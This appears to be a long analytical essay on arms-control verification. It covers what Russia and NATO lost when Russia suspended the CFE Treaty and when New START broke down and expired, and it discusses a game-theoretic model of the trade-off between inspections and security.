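President Putin announced a freeze on the treaty in April 2007 and gave formal notice in July. *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2007), a meeting record from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), includes Russia's statement from the day the suspension began. Russia said it would stop providing information and receiving inspectors. It would also stop sending its own inspectors abroad, though no other party had asked it to.

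Russia still sent a separate report on its forces to the other 55 OSCE members, but the Arms Control Association judged it less precise about weapons and their locations than the treaty data. A year later, Russia gave the treaty's members a one-page summary of its figures for 2009. According to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, a Russian delegate explained, when asked, that the total for the Leningrad Military District left out the Pskov division. A full declaration would have let the other parties look up the division themselves and then ask to inspect it.

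In 2007, the NATO allies said they had chosen "not to respond in kind at this stage" and would take part in that week's data exchange (*Alliance's statement on the Russian Federation's "suspension" of its CFE obligations*).

The evidence that NATO's figures reached Moscow is indirect but strong. The treaty required each party to send its data to all the others, and the State Department reported in August 2011 that the United States and its allies had continued to observe their obligations. That November, Washington announced that it would stop giving Russia the annual data, which would have made little sense if it had already stopped. American officials also quoted the figures to Russian negotiators. In a 2008 State Department cable, Assistant Secretary Daniel Fried points out that, according to its current treaty data, the United States had 90 tanks in Europe against a ceiling of about 4,000.

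Moscow later played down what it had received. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment on the Decision* (2011) said that Russia neither provided military information nor "lays claim to receiving it", and that all the parties were therefore in the same position. Russia may never have asked for the data, but the other parties sent it anyway, so their positions on data were very different until late 2011.

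Russia and NATO's members were closer to equal on inspections. NATO's members did not withdraw Russia's right to inspect their bases until November 2011, but Russia had stopped using it. Russia therefore received four years of declarations without checking them on the ground under the treaty.

In *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Lachowski (2009) wrote that Russia "actually loses much" by giving up its insight into its neighbours' forces, but also that every other party was still carrying out the treaty in full. If both are true, Russia must have lost mainly the inspections, through its own suspension of the treaty.

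| Period | Russian data for NATO members | NATO members' data for Russia | Inspections in Russia | Russian inspections in NATO countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 December 2007 | Full | Full | About 50 a year, by all parties | Allowed |
| December 2007 to November 2011 | None under the treaty; some voluntary summaries | Full | Russia refused all requests | Allowed, but Russia had stopped making them |
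| From late November 2011 | None under the treaty | None under the treaty; voluntary notice of significant changes | None | Barred |

### Why NATO waited

The allies agreed to take the "high road" at a meeting on 15 November 2007, a month before the suspension, according to another leaked cable from the U.S. State Department (2007). They would at first keep exchanging data and accepting inspections while they worked out what Russia's decision meant in practice.

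They also hoped to bring Russia back. Moscow had described the suspension as reversible within a fairly short time, said it had no plans for a massive build-up, and kept attending the treaty's consultative group in Vienna. The dispute seemed open to a bargain over a revised treaty, signed in 1999, that replaced the limits on the two Cold War blocs with limits on each country. Russia had ratified the revised treaty and wanted it in force, but NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when it signed.

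Under NATO's proposed "parallel actions package", allies would have started ratifying while Russia resumed its withdrawals. Boese reports in *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* that the package also offered later talks on Russia's other complaints, including the flank limits. Cutting off the data would probably have made these talks harder, and sending it took NATO little effort. The data also supported NATO's position. Russia complained that NATO's expansion had put it at a military disadvantage, but the United States had declared only 90 tanks.

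Keeping the treaty alive also let NATO continue inspecting countries other than Russia. In the first eleven months of 2010, American and allied teams made 45 inspections in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Ukraine, according to the State Department. (Five of those in Ukraine took place under bilateral agreements that borrowed the treaty's procedures.) Belarus, Russia's close ally, accepted more visits than the treaty required if the visitors paid for them. The hope of a deal better explains why NATO kept sending data to Moscow. Access to the other countries did not depend on sending that data, since in 2011 the allies cut off Russia alone and continued with everyone else.

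The policy's disadvantages grew with time. Rydmark (2010), in *The Future of the CFE Regime*, a paper for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, pointed out that Norway and Turkey still had to observe the flank limits while Russia could station forces near them as it liked. Russia thus benefited from its neighbours' restraint without showing any itself, and it received their data without having to provide its own.

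NATO said in the spring of 2008 that the situation "cannot last indefinitely", and its leaders said much the same at their Lisbon summit in November 2010. By then the warning had little force, because Russia had suspended the treaty almost three years earlier and had not lost any data. The Russian government also said, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that calling NATO's proposals constructive "would be at least naive".

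### What NATO could no longer see

Russia rejected 90 inspection requests from the United States and its allies between December 2007 and November 2010, including 31 in the last eleven months of that period. It also sent none of the yearly figures or updates that the treaty required.

Western governments still had two other sources of official Russian data. Under the Vienna Document, a separate agreement, OSCE members exchange information about their forces and accept some inspections. They also report to one another in the Global Exchange of Military Information. Neither arrangement limits how many weapons a state may have.

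The State Department's 2011 report used Russia's Vienna Document data to track combat aircraft that Russia kept in Ukraine with its naval forces. The figures for January 2009 seemed to show more aircraft than Russia's agreement with Ukraine allowed, but those for January 2010 did not. The Global Exchange data indicated that considerable equipment was in Abkhazia and South Ossetia after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. The report matched this equipment to two Russian units and concluded that Russia was probably within the revised treaty's flank limits.

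The State Department was less sure what weapons had arrived since. For rocket launchers and short-range missiles that Russia had reportedly moved to South Ossetia, it relied on Russian press reports quoting military officials, and added the caution "if accurate". Inspectors might have settled such questions by counting the weapons, at least at bases in Russia itself.

Lachowski thought that the Vienna Document could not satisfactorily replace the treaty, and Rydmark knew of no other arrangement with nearly as many regular visits to Russian bases. Russia's Foreign Ministry, however, claimed in 2011 that the Vienna Document, the Global Exchange and Open Skies together gave "necessary and sufficient transparency". The ministry had a reason to rate these alternatives highly, because it was explaining why Russia would not miss NATO's data. Still, both assessments could be right. Less detailed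 figures may be enough for Russia to monitor NATO's armies, most of which were shrinking, but not enough for NATO to monitor Russia's, which had just fought a war with a neighbour.

The State Department found that none of Russia's breaches, including its refusal of data and inspections, were "militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole". It called the suspension extremely serious, but mainly because of its effect on the treaty and on cooperation with Russia. The finding is useful evidence because the US government was denouncing Russia's conduct and had every reason to describe the harm in full. But it covers only the alliance as a whole, and in the same report the department acknowledged that foreign troops stationed in a country without its consent matter militarily to that country.

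The strongest case for a larger loss is Georgia, which Russia invaded less than nine months after the suspension began. Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, argued that inspections could have given advance notice of Russia's preparations. They might have done so if a team had visited the right base in the right weeks. A notification that a unit near the border had gained 10% more armour would also have been a clue, though a government planning a surprise attack would have been tempted not to send one. Lachowski found no hard evidence of a direct connection between the suspension and the war, but he called their timing striking.

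### How much did Moscow mind being watched?

In November 2007 General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of Russia's General Staff, addressed the Duma, the lower house of parliament, before it voted unanimously for suspension. In Felgenhauer's account, he complained that the treaty "allows the US to constantly monitor Russian troops and their readiness" in European Russia. The treaty gave Russian officers the same right to visit American bases in Europe. His complaint suggests that the General Staff valued those visits less than it disliked the ones it received, as does Russia's decision to give up its own inspections voluntarily.

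Felgenhauer goes further and suggests that ending the inspections may have been the Kremlin's main aim. The official record gives this less support. In its statement of 12 December, Russia said that in return for resuming the treaty it wanted compensation for NATO's expansion, restraint in stationing forces abroad, an end to the flank limits on its own territory, treaty membership for the Baltic states and Slovenia, and the revised treaty in force as soon as possible. None of these demands would have reduced the number of inspectors in Russia. Felgenhauer himself says the military was mostly annoyed by the flank limits, which its forces in the Caucasus regularly exceeded.

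Russia also kept accepting Open Skies flights and exchanging Vienna Document data after 2007, so it had not decided to hide its forces altogether. Baluyevsky's speech is good evidence that the military objected more to being inspected than to losing its own inspections, but much weaker evidence that this was why Russia suspended the treaty.

### The cut-off in 2011

In 2010 the Obama administration tried to make a new start by appointing Victoria Nuland as special envoy for the treaty. Between June and December, American and Russian officials met seven times to discuss a framework for new negotiations. The talks had stalled by mid-2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. Russia would not resume its duties under the old treaty or accept the principle that foreign troops need the host country's consent. It could hardly accept that principle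 for Georgia because it had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states.

On 22 November 2011 Nuland, by then the State Department's spokeswoman, announced that the United States would no longer accept Russian inspections under the treaty or give Russia its notifications and annual data. Reuters quoted her as saying that it was "important to take some countermeasures" after Russia had not carried out the treaty for four years. She did not claim that Russia had been exploiting the data. The United States acted because the talks had failed and reciprocity had become a matter of principle. It responded much faster when Russia suspended New START in 2023.

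Eurasia Daily Monitor's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* reported that NATO's other treaty members made similar announcements that day and a week later, as did Georgia. They first withheld the figures due to Russia in mid-December. All of them continued to carry out the treaty with its other members, and the United States promised to resume with Russia if Russia did.

Russia could still get some of NATO's data after the cut-off. The allies said they would continue to tell Russia voluntarily about any "significant" changes to their forces in Europe. Belarus also remained a full party to the treaty, so it was entitled to everything that NATO's members declared. Nothing practical prevented Belarus from passing the figures to Russia, which trusted it enough to ask it in 2015 to represent Russia in the treaty's consultative group.

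The Russian Foreign Ministry saw "nothing dramatic" in the decision, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in December that it had "absolutely no meaning for us", according to TASS's *Russia calm about U.S. CFE move*. Governments rarely admit that a countermeasure has hurt them, but Russia's actions were consistent with these statements. It did not resume its treaty duties to get the data back, and in March 2015 it also stopped attending the consultative group.

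In a treaty with many members, those that stay therefore partly decide what a departing state loses. Russia had the most to lose on paper, but it kept receiving data on all 29 other members for four years, while they received nothing from Russia under the treaty. Cutting Russia off immediately would have prevented this advantage but, judging by its response in 2011, would probably not have brought it back.

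### The end of the treaty in 2023

By the time Russia formally withdrew in 2023, no access remained between it and NATO. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes a senior State Department official as saying that the withdrawal would "change nothing on the ground". It also quotes Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg, who observed that the 29 remaining members were still putting a lot of energy into the treaty. He thought its remaining value lay in the information exchange and inspections, and no longer in its limits on weapons.

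NATO's members nevertheless suspended the treaty that December, citing its limits as their reason. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, said that the treaty restricted allied planning, deployments and exercises while Russia was free to do as it liked. Much like Russia in 2007, the allies gave up a guaranteed view of other countries' forces to remove the limits on their own.

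Belarus, from which Russian troops had invaded Ukraine the year before, mattered most here. Poland had already stopped applying parts of the treaty to Belarus in March. The suspension ended legal duties but let each ally keep exchanging data voluntarily, and several soon listed the provisions they meant to keep, as Giveh and Kimball reported. American officials told them that the United States would also continue to comply fully with the Vienna Document, by then the only part of Europe's post-Cold War system of conventional arms control still operating.

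## What did each side stop seeing when New START broke down and expired?

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base for almost six years, and the two governments had not exchanged data on their forces for more than three. The expiry lifted the limits on long-range nuclear weapons, but Russia had already ended most of the access by suspending the treaty in February 2023. The United States withheld its own data within about a month, whereas it had taken four years to stop sharing information with Russia under the CFE Treaty.

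### From the pandemic to the expiry

Until the pandemic, both militaries used nearly every inspection the treaty allowed. They made 328 between them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Life for New START?* (2020). The maximum was 36 a year, or 324 over nine years, so they can have skipped very few. They had also exchanged more than 20,000 notifications by the end of 2020. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, later put the total at 25,000 in a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026).

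The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. According to NTI, they also stopped meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they settled disputes about the treaty. Data exchanges and notifications continued because they required no travel. Inspections were still paused when Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in February 2021.

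The United States tried to restart inspections in 2022. Russia blocked them that August and postponed a meeting of the commission in November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). On 31 January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in violation for refusing inspections. The next day Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador to the United States, said arms control could not move forward while Washington kept to a policy of "inflicting strategic defeat on Russia", the Arms Control Association reported.

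Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball 2026), he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would resume its duties. He later said Russia would still keep to the numerical limits. Russia took part in the September 2022 data exchange but had stopped sending notifications by March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

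The State Department then withheld its March data update from Russia, calling this "a lawful countermeasure" in a statement quoted by Defense Daily. Russia had also stopped sharing telemetry, and the United States responded with matching measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States also barred Russian inspectors from American bases.

| Kind of access | How it stopped | After 5 February 2026 |
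|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Joint pause in March 2020; Russian refusal in August 2022 | None |
| Data exchange | Russian suspension in February 2023; the United States withheld its March update | None |
| Notifications | Russia stopped by March 2023; the United States followed | Launch notices only |
| Telemetry | Russian suspension in 2023; the United States followed | None |
| Consultative commission | Joint pause in 2020; Russia postponed the November 2022 meeting, then stopped taking part | None |
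| Promise not to interfere with satellites | Expiry of the treaty | None under New START |

The two countries still tell each other about missile launches (Dumbacher 2026, *Nukes Without Limits*), but these notices don't show how many warheads are on the missiles at a base.

The last row of the table, the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, is the only protection of access that lasted until New START expired. The ABM, INF and START I treaties had contained the same promise, but none of them was still in force. Dumbacher worries most about the satellites that watch for missile launches. If one of them stops working, analysts may now suspect that an attack is under way, because New START no longer bars the other side from interfering with it.

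### What Russia gave up

Russia lost its view of American forces through its own decision. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher in an interview that inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russian forces, and that "the flip side is true for the Russians".

Washington partly made up for Russia's loss of information by publishing its totals. On 1 March 2023 it had 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to State Department figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Bielby's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate* reports that the department called on Moscow to return to the treaty's transparency measures. So in the spring of 2023 Russia still knew how many warheads Washington claimed to have deployed, but it no longer received the breakdown by base or the notices of each missile's movements, and it could not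 send anyone to check.

Those details mattered for Russia's longest-running complaint, which was about the submarine launch tubes and bombers that the United States had converted to get under the limits. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START’s Uncertain Future* (2023) observed that a return to full implementation would let Russia pursue the matter. When Russia suspended the treaty, it gave up the inspections that let it examine the conversions and the commission where it could dispute them.

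The complaint has since become more pressing. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the closed tubes, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. Russia could learn of the funding from the law itself, and the Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take months or years, long enough for it to be detected by satellite. Warheads added to the missiles already on board would be harder to detect that way. Each missile carries an average of four or five warheads and can carry eight. The Federation thinks the Navy could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads as submarines return to port in turn.

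Russian officials have said little in public about missing any of this. In 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov objected to discussing arms control separately from the rest of the relationship with Washington. In February 2026 he asked for "far-reaching shifts" in American policy before any talks on strategic weapons. Putin made resuming inspections conditional on large political concessions, so he presumably thought Washington wanted the inspections more than Moscow did.

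Putin's offer of 22 September 2025 points the same way. He said Russia would observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too, but he did not propose restoring inspections or data exchanges. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days after the treaty ended, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This promise makes sense only if Russia expects to notice a sizeable American build-up without inspectors.

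Russia had good reason to care more about the limits than about the access. Its forces were already below the warhead limit when the treaty took effect in 2011, and Aleksey Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the Duma's defence committee, called New START "essentially a treaty on limiting the American strategic forces". *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the remark to show that the United States made a bad bargain, but it also helps explain why Putin tried to keep the treaty's limits and not the access.

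### Could the United States still tell whether Russia kept to the limits?

The State Department had to report to Congress every year on how the treaty was working. In its last three reports before the treaty expired, the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, according to NTI. It did not say that Russia had exceeded the limit.

| Year covered | What the State Department concluded about Russian forces |
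|---|---|
| 2022 | Could not determine that Russia stayed within the warhead limit all year; Russia was probably under it at the end of the year, and any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| 2023 | Could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit; no significant activity above the limits as of 1 July |
| 2024 | Could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit; Russia was probably close to it for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times; "high confidence" that there was no large-scale activity above the limits |

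The State Department had warned that American confidence in Russia's compliance "will diminish over time" without verification, as quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. It thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, but two years later, in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), it suspected that Russia had slightly exceeded it. The department remained confident that it would have detected a large excess.

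On 3 February 2026, two days before New START expired, Gottemoeller told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the treaty had kept Russia within all three of its limits despite the suspension, and that the United States had been "able to confirm the deployments through our national technical means". Her testimony seemed to contradict the State Department's reports. If her statement covered warheads, the department had been too cautious for three years in a row.

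Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Gottemoeller whether American intelligence could fully make up for the loss of verification. Gottemoeller acknowledged the State Department's concern about the warhead limit but said the department had been unable to confirm a breach. She called on-site inspection "vital".

The apparent conflict comes from treating New START's three limits as one. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use, and 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START*, each side can probably monitor the first two limits with its own satellites and other sensors, but will find the warhead limit harder to monitor. Gottemoeller's opening statement holds for missiles, launchers and bombers. For warheads, the State Department's strongest claim was that it had seen no large excess over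 the limit.

The failure to confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit is also weaker evidence of poor intelligence than it sounds. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Even if American analysts could estimate the total to within 2%, which would be very good for objects hidden under nose cones, their margin of error would be about 31 warheads either way, too wide to tell whether Russia was over the limit. If Russia had stayed at the 1,447 warheads it declared in September 2020, the same analysts could easily have confirmed compliance.

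Russia declared that increase of 102 warheads in two years and was entitled to make it, but inspections had stopped before it happened, so no American officer checked it on the ground. After START I expired in 2009, analysts could start from a declaration backed by recent inspections, but after 2023 they had to rely on one made more than two years after the last inspection.

Missing notifications may explain part of the State Department's suspicion about 2024. Gottemoeller suggested that Russia might have taken some submarines out of deployment without telling anyone. For example, if a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each has its missiles unloaded for a long overhaul, those 64 warheads no longer count towards the limit. An analyst who wasn't notified may keep counting them, which adds about 4% to the estimate. Russia would then have appeared to break the limit while obeying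 it. Gottemoeller offered this only as a possibility, but it shows that losing routine notifications can matter as much as losing inspections.

The suspicion also shows that American intelligence can do more than count launchers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the finding about 2024 came from national technical means. American agencies could evidently estimate warhead numbers precisely enough to suspect a small excess, but not to prove it.

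Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks Russia has probably loaded extra warheads in secret on a much larger scale. He points out that the United States carried out no inspections after March 2020, that Russia has broken many other agreements, and that critics doubted the warhead count even while inspectors were working. These are good reasons to think Russia could have cheated, but his case would be stronger with evidence that it did. Loading on that scale would also contradict the State Department's high-confidence judgement, at least for 2024.

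At the February hearing, Senator Tom Cotton asked the witnesses to imagine that Russia was already exceeding the limit. Admiral Charles Richard, the retired head of US Strategic Command, replied that nobody could be sure it was not: "Probably not. Might." Timothy Morrison, a White House official in Trump's first term, said he would not be surprised. Both men were out of office, and neither claimed to be reporting new intelligence.

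### What the forecasts got right

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in February 2019 that nothing could replace the "eyes-on/hands on ability" that inspections gave, as quoted by Vaddi. Events have supported him on the number of warheads, since three years of monitoring Russia without inspectors produced three reports that could not confirm its compliance.

The command's later leaders were less worried about the effect on its mission. In August 2020 Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, the deputy head of Strategic Command, said the military was "agnostic" about extending the treaty and could do its job with or without it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He did think New START improved international security. The two generals were answering different questions, since a commander may have enough weapons to deter an attack even if he can't replace the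 counts that inspectors provided.

Richard made the most testable forecast. Before his confirmation in 2019, he wrote that without the treaty's data and inspections, the intelligence agencies "would likely have to adjust" what they collected and bought. A year later, the Congressional Budget Office said that the United States could launch more satellites or buy more commercial images, both at high cost. Its example was $1.1 billion for two satellites that detect missile launches. Those satellites would not help count warheads, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost.

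Most intelligence spending is secret, so public budgets do not reliably show whether the agencies followed this advice, but the visible changes go against it. The Federation of American Scientists reports cuts at the State Department, at the office for nuclear non-proliferation in the Department of Energy's weapons agency, and at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That last office coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not run their satellites, so the cuts do not prove that the United States is watching Russian missiles less closely. Still, there is little sign in them that the government is spending heavily to replace what it lost.

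The break in training may take longer to repair. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told Dumbacher that experienced people used to train the next generation, and that "that train has been broken now". An inspector who joined in 2020 could have spent six years in the job without visiting a Russian base.

Elliott also said the loss might lead to worst-case planning. Intelligence estimates would widen from a narrow figure to a range, and cautious commanders would "probably ask for more stuff". So far, the main reason for requests for more weapons has been the growth of rival arsenals. In 2023 a bipartisan commission on US nuclear strategy recommended preparing to add warheads because it expected the United States to face two nuclear rivals of similar strength. In June 2024 Vaddi, by then a White House official, warned that the country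 might need a larger deployed force if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. Neither argument depends on having lost sight of Russian missiles. In its nuclear guidance that year, the Biden administration did not order an increase.

The worst-case planning described at the hearing concerned China, which has never exchanged nuclear data with the United States under a treaty. Richard said that at Strategic Command he had a rule for intelligence figures on China's forces: "double it or triple it". He also cut the time that analysts expected China to need by half or more. He was responding to forecasts that had repeatedly turned out too low, so the rule had some basis. American estimates of China's stockpile have risen from the low hundreds in 2019 to the low 600s. Still, tripling an estimate leaves a much wider margin than anyone at the hearing proposed for Russia, where more than a decade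 of declarations had given analysts a starting point.

Even if uncertainty about Russia did lead the United States to add warheads, the first few hundred might cost little. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2020 that a force of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads would add nothing to the Pentagon's planned costs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Schneider cites the same office's estimate that reaching 3,500 would cost only $100 million. The warheads and the missiles to carry them already exist. Returning to the 6,000 warheads of START I would cost about $88 billion, plus $4 billion to $10 billion a year, even under the cheaper approach. The Federation of American Scientists adds that putting more warheads on the land-based missiles would take crews and time away from the already delayed programme to replace those missiles.

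### Limits without inspections

President Trump at first said Putin's offer of September 2025 "sounds like a good idea". He never formally accepted it, and in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." Not accepting the offer affected the treaty's limits but gave up no inspections, because Putin had offered none.

At the February hearing, Senator Tim Kaine challenged Richard's objection that a one-year extension without verification would give the United States little confidence in Russian compliance. Kaine said the United States already had no such confidence, so nothing would change the day after the treaty expired. "That wouldn't change," Richard agreed. His stronger objection was that the extension would stop the United States from rearranging its own forces to deal with China.

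Richard wanted to reopen the four closed tubes on each submarine immediately, and then put more warheads on land-based missiles. He would accept a future agreement only if it covered China as well as Russia, included every kind of nuclear weapon, and came with verification and penalties for cheating.

At the same hearing he told Senator Jack Reed that verification narrows the "error bars" around intelligence estimates, but that this benefit was "very minor" compared with the weapons Russia and China could build outside any limit. Yet he refused to extend the limits without verification. These positions seem inconsistent unless verification is worth more to a state that has limited its own force. A government that holds itself to 1,550 warheads needs to know whether its rival does the same, while one that is free to add warheads can build more in case its estimate is wrong.

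Morrison cared more about bargaining power. He repeated a claim by former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo that New START limited 92% of the American arsenal but only 45% of Russia's, because it left out shorter-range weapons. He said that in 2020 the first Trump administration had been willing to extend the treaty for a year in return for talks on a cap covering all warheads, while Putin was now asking for a similar extension and offering nothing for it. Morrison also doubted that New START's inspections and telemetry rules would be adequate for a cap on shorter-range weapons.

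Morrison questioned the value of access by asking, as the strategist Fred Iklé had, what a state can do after it detects cheating. He argued that catching a violation achieves little unless the United States can respond quickly, and that its weapons factories could not, having made almost no new plutonium cores for warheads since 1989. The argument is fair for a violation that calls for new weapons, but if Russia loaded more warheads onto its missiles, the United States could do the same with some of the thousands it has in storage.

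Gottemoeller supported the extension because she feared that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States. Keeping both countries at 1,550 warheads for another year would prevent that while the Pentagon went on preparing for China. She said that the United States would have to use its sensors to watch for a Russian upload and determine, "if we can", whether one was happening. She thus acknowledged that Russia might use the year to add warheads that the United States could not count by satellite. But the United States faced the same risk without an extension, and Russia could then add them legally.

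Some experts wanted the two countries to resume inspections and data exchanges before the treaty expired, to give any informal extension a reliable starting point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). This would have addressed Richard's complaint about verification, but not the one about China. The treaty expired before the countries tried this.

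American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi as the treaty was expiring. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Asked afterwards about a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said he knew of none, according to the news report *State Department Official*. His colleague Thomas DiNanno had said in Geneva on 6 February that the United States could draw on its stored weapons if the president ordered it. Five days later, Lavrov promised to observe the limits. Both governments were still describing what they might do, and neither had announced that it was adding stored warheads to its deployed missiles.

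### What Congress and outside analysts lost

When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the executive branch to report on the treaty while it was in force. Those duties ended in February 2026, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out. The government no longer has to certify each year that American satellites and other sensors are good enough to monitor Russia's compliance, or warn the Senate of signs that Russia plans to break out of the limits. Annual reports on the treaty and on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons have also stopped.

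Congress could restore most of this by passing a law, whatever Russia does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the annual defence bill require reports before any US increase above the old limits, including an assessment of how Russia and China would respond. Until then, the public has lost its regular official account of how confident the government is about Russian forces, at a time when that confidence has become harder to judge.

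Independent estimates now disagree most about how many warheads Russia could deploy if it loaded its missiles fully. Among the estimates Schneider collects, the Federation of American Scientists puts the figure at 2,475 and Vaddi at about 2,800. Schneider thinks the Federation's figure could be as much as 2,000 too low. The estimates he collects for the United States run from roughly 3,000 to 3,700. The wider range for Russia fits the difference in openness between the two countries, but most of it comes from Schneider alone, who believes Russia's newest missiles can carry more than the Soviet models they replaced.

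Inspectors alone could not have settled that dispute, because they counted the warheads a missile was carrying, not the number it could hold. Telemetry and the exhibitions of new missiles would have helped more. A proposal by the Federation of American Scientists and a Princeton researcher would have the same gap. Each country would use satellites, with some cooperation from the other, to verify the number of missile launchers and track bombers. This would not require inspectors on Russian soil, but it would mainly confirm the figures that are already easiest to check by satellite.

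The Federation now describes the loading of Russian missiles with phrases such as "thought to have been reduced." It had always estimated the loading, but it used to be able to check its estimates twice a year against a total that Russia declared. The last Russian total available dates from September 2022.

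## When does a state lose more by not seeing than it gains by hiding?

Any government thinking of leaving a treaty has to weigh the information it will lose against the secrets it can keep. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023, it gave up its own inspections but also kept Western inspectors out of its bases. General Baluyevsky's complaint about American monitoring suggests that Moscow saw keeping them out as a gain.

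### Why inspections can be dangerous

Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think it is the main reason rivals keep arming when an agreement would save them both money. A state could dispel fear of cheating by letting the other side inspect, so that fear can't be the whole explanation.

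Their model has two states. One can secretly build weapons, while the other watches it and can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. Under a deal, the watching state offers the other better terms in their dispute and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, secret cheating doesn't pay if

(*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)) × *L* ≥ *aG* − *c*

*a* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *L* is the reward the cheater forfeits when the deal ends, *G* is what it would gain from the new weapons, and *c* is the cost of trying. The bracket on the left is the chance that the deal ends, because in the model everyone learns of the weapons once they exist.

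As an invented example, suppose *a* is 10%, *L* is 10, *G* is 60 and *c* is 1. The right side comes to 5, so the chance of detection must be at least 44%. If the state could arm faster, so that *a* rose to 15% and nothing else changed, the chance of detection would have to be at least 76%.

If satellites and spies can do that well on their own, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, the inspected state has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may improve the other side's chances in a war. With enough access, the watching state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that happened once access gave a 60% chance of detection, a deal in the first example would be possible anywhere between 44% and 60%. If it happened at 30%, no deal would be both checkable and safe.

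In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections pose no danger, however tempting cheating is. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

The model also includes something like withdrawal, in which the inspected state openly shuts out the inspectors and then starts to arm. The other side responds at once, but it has lost the military advantage of access. The inspected state loses no information by leaving, because in the main version of the model only the other side was watching. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm. But they study when states make deals, so they don't work out what a state loses when it can no longer see its rival.

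### How well does the history fit?

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors tried to verify that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, note that almost all the obstructed visits involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request could endanger the regime.

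Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which permanent inspectors would have made difficult. Saddam could have had both reasons for keeping inspectors out.

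Their evidence from the years between the world wars is cleaner. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to agree on armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly turn to military use. Inspections could have helped, and the Allies had already used them to check German disarmament. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Britain wanted to hide this weakness from possible enemies and also from France, which might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

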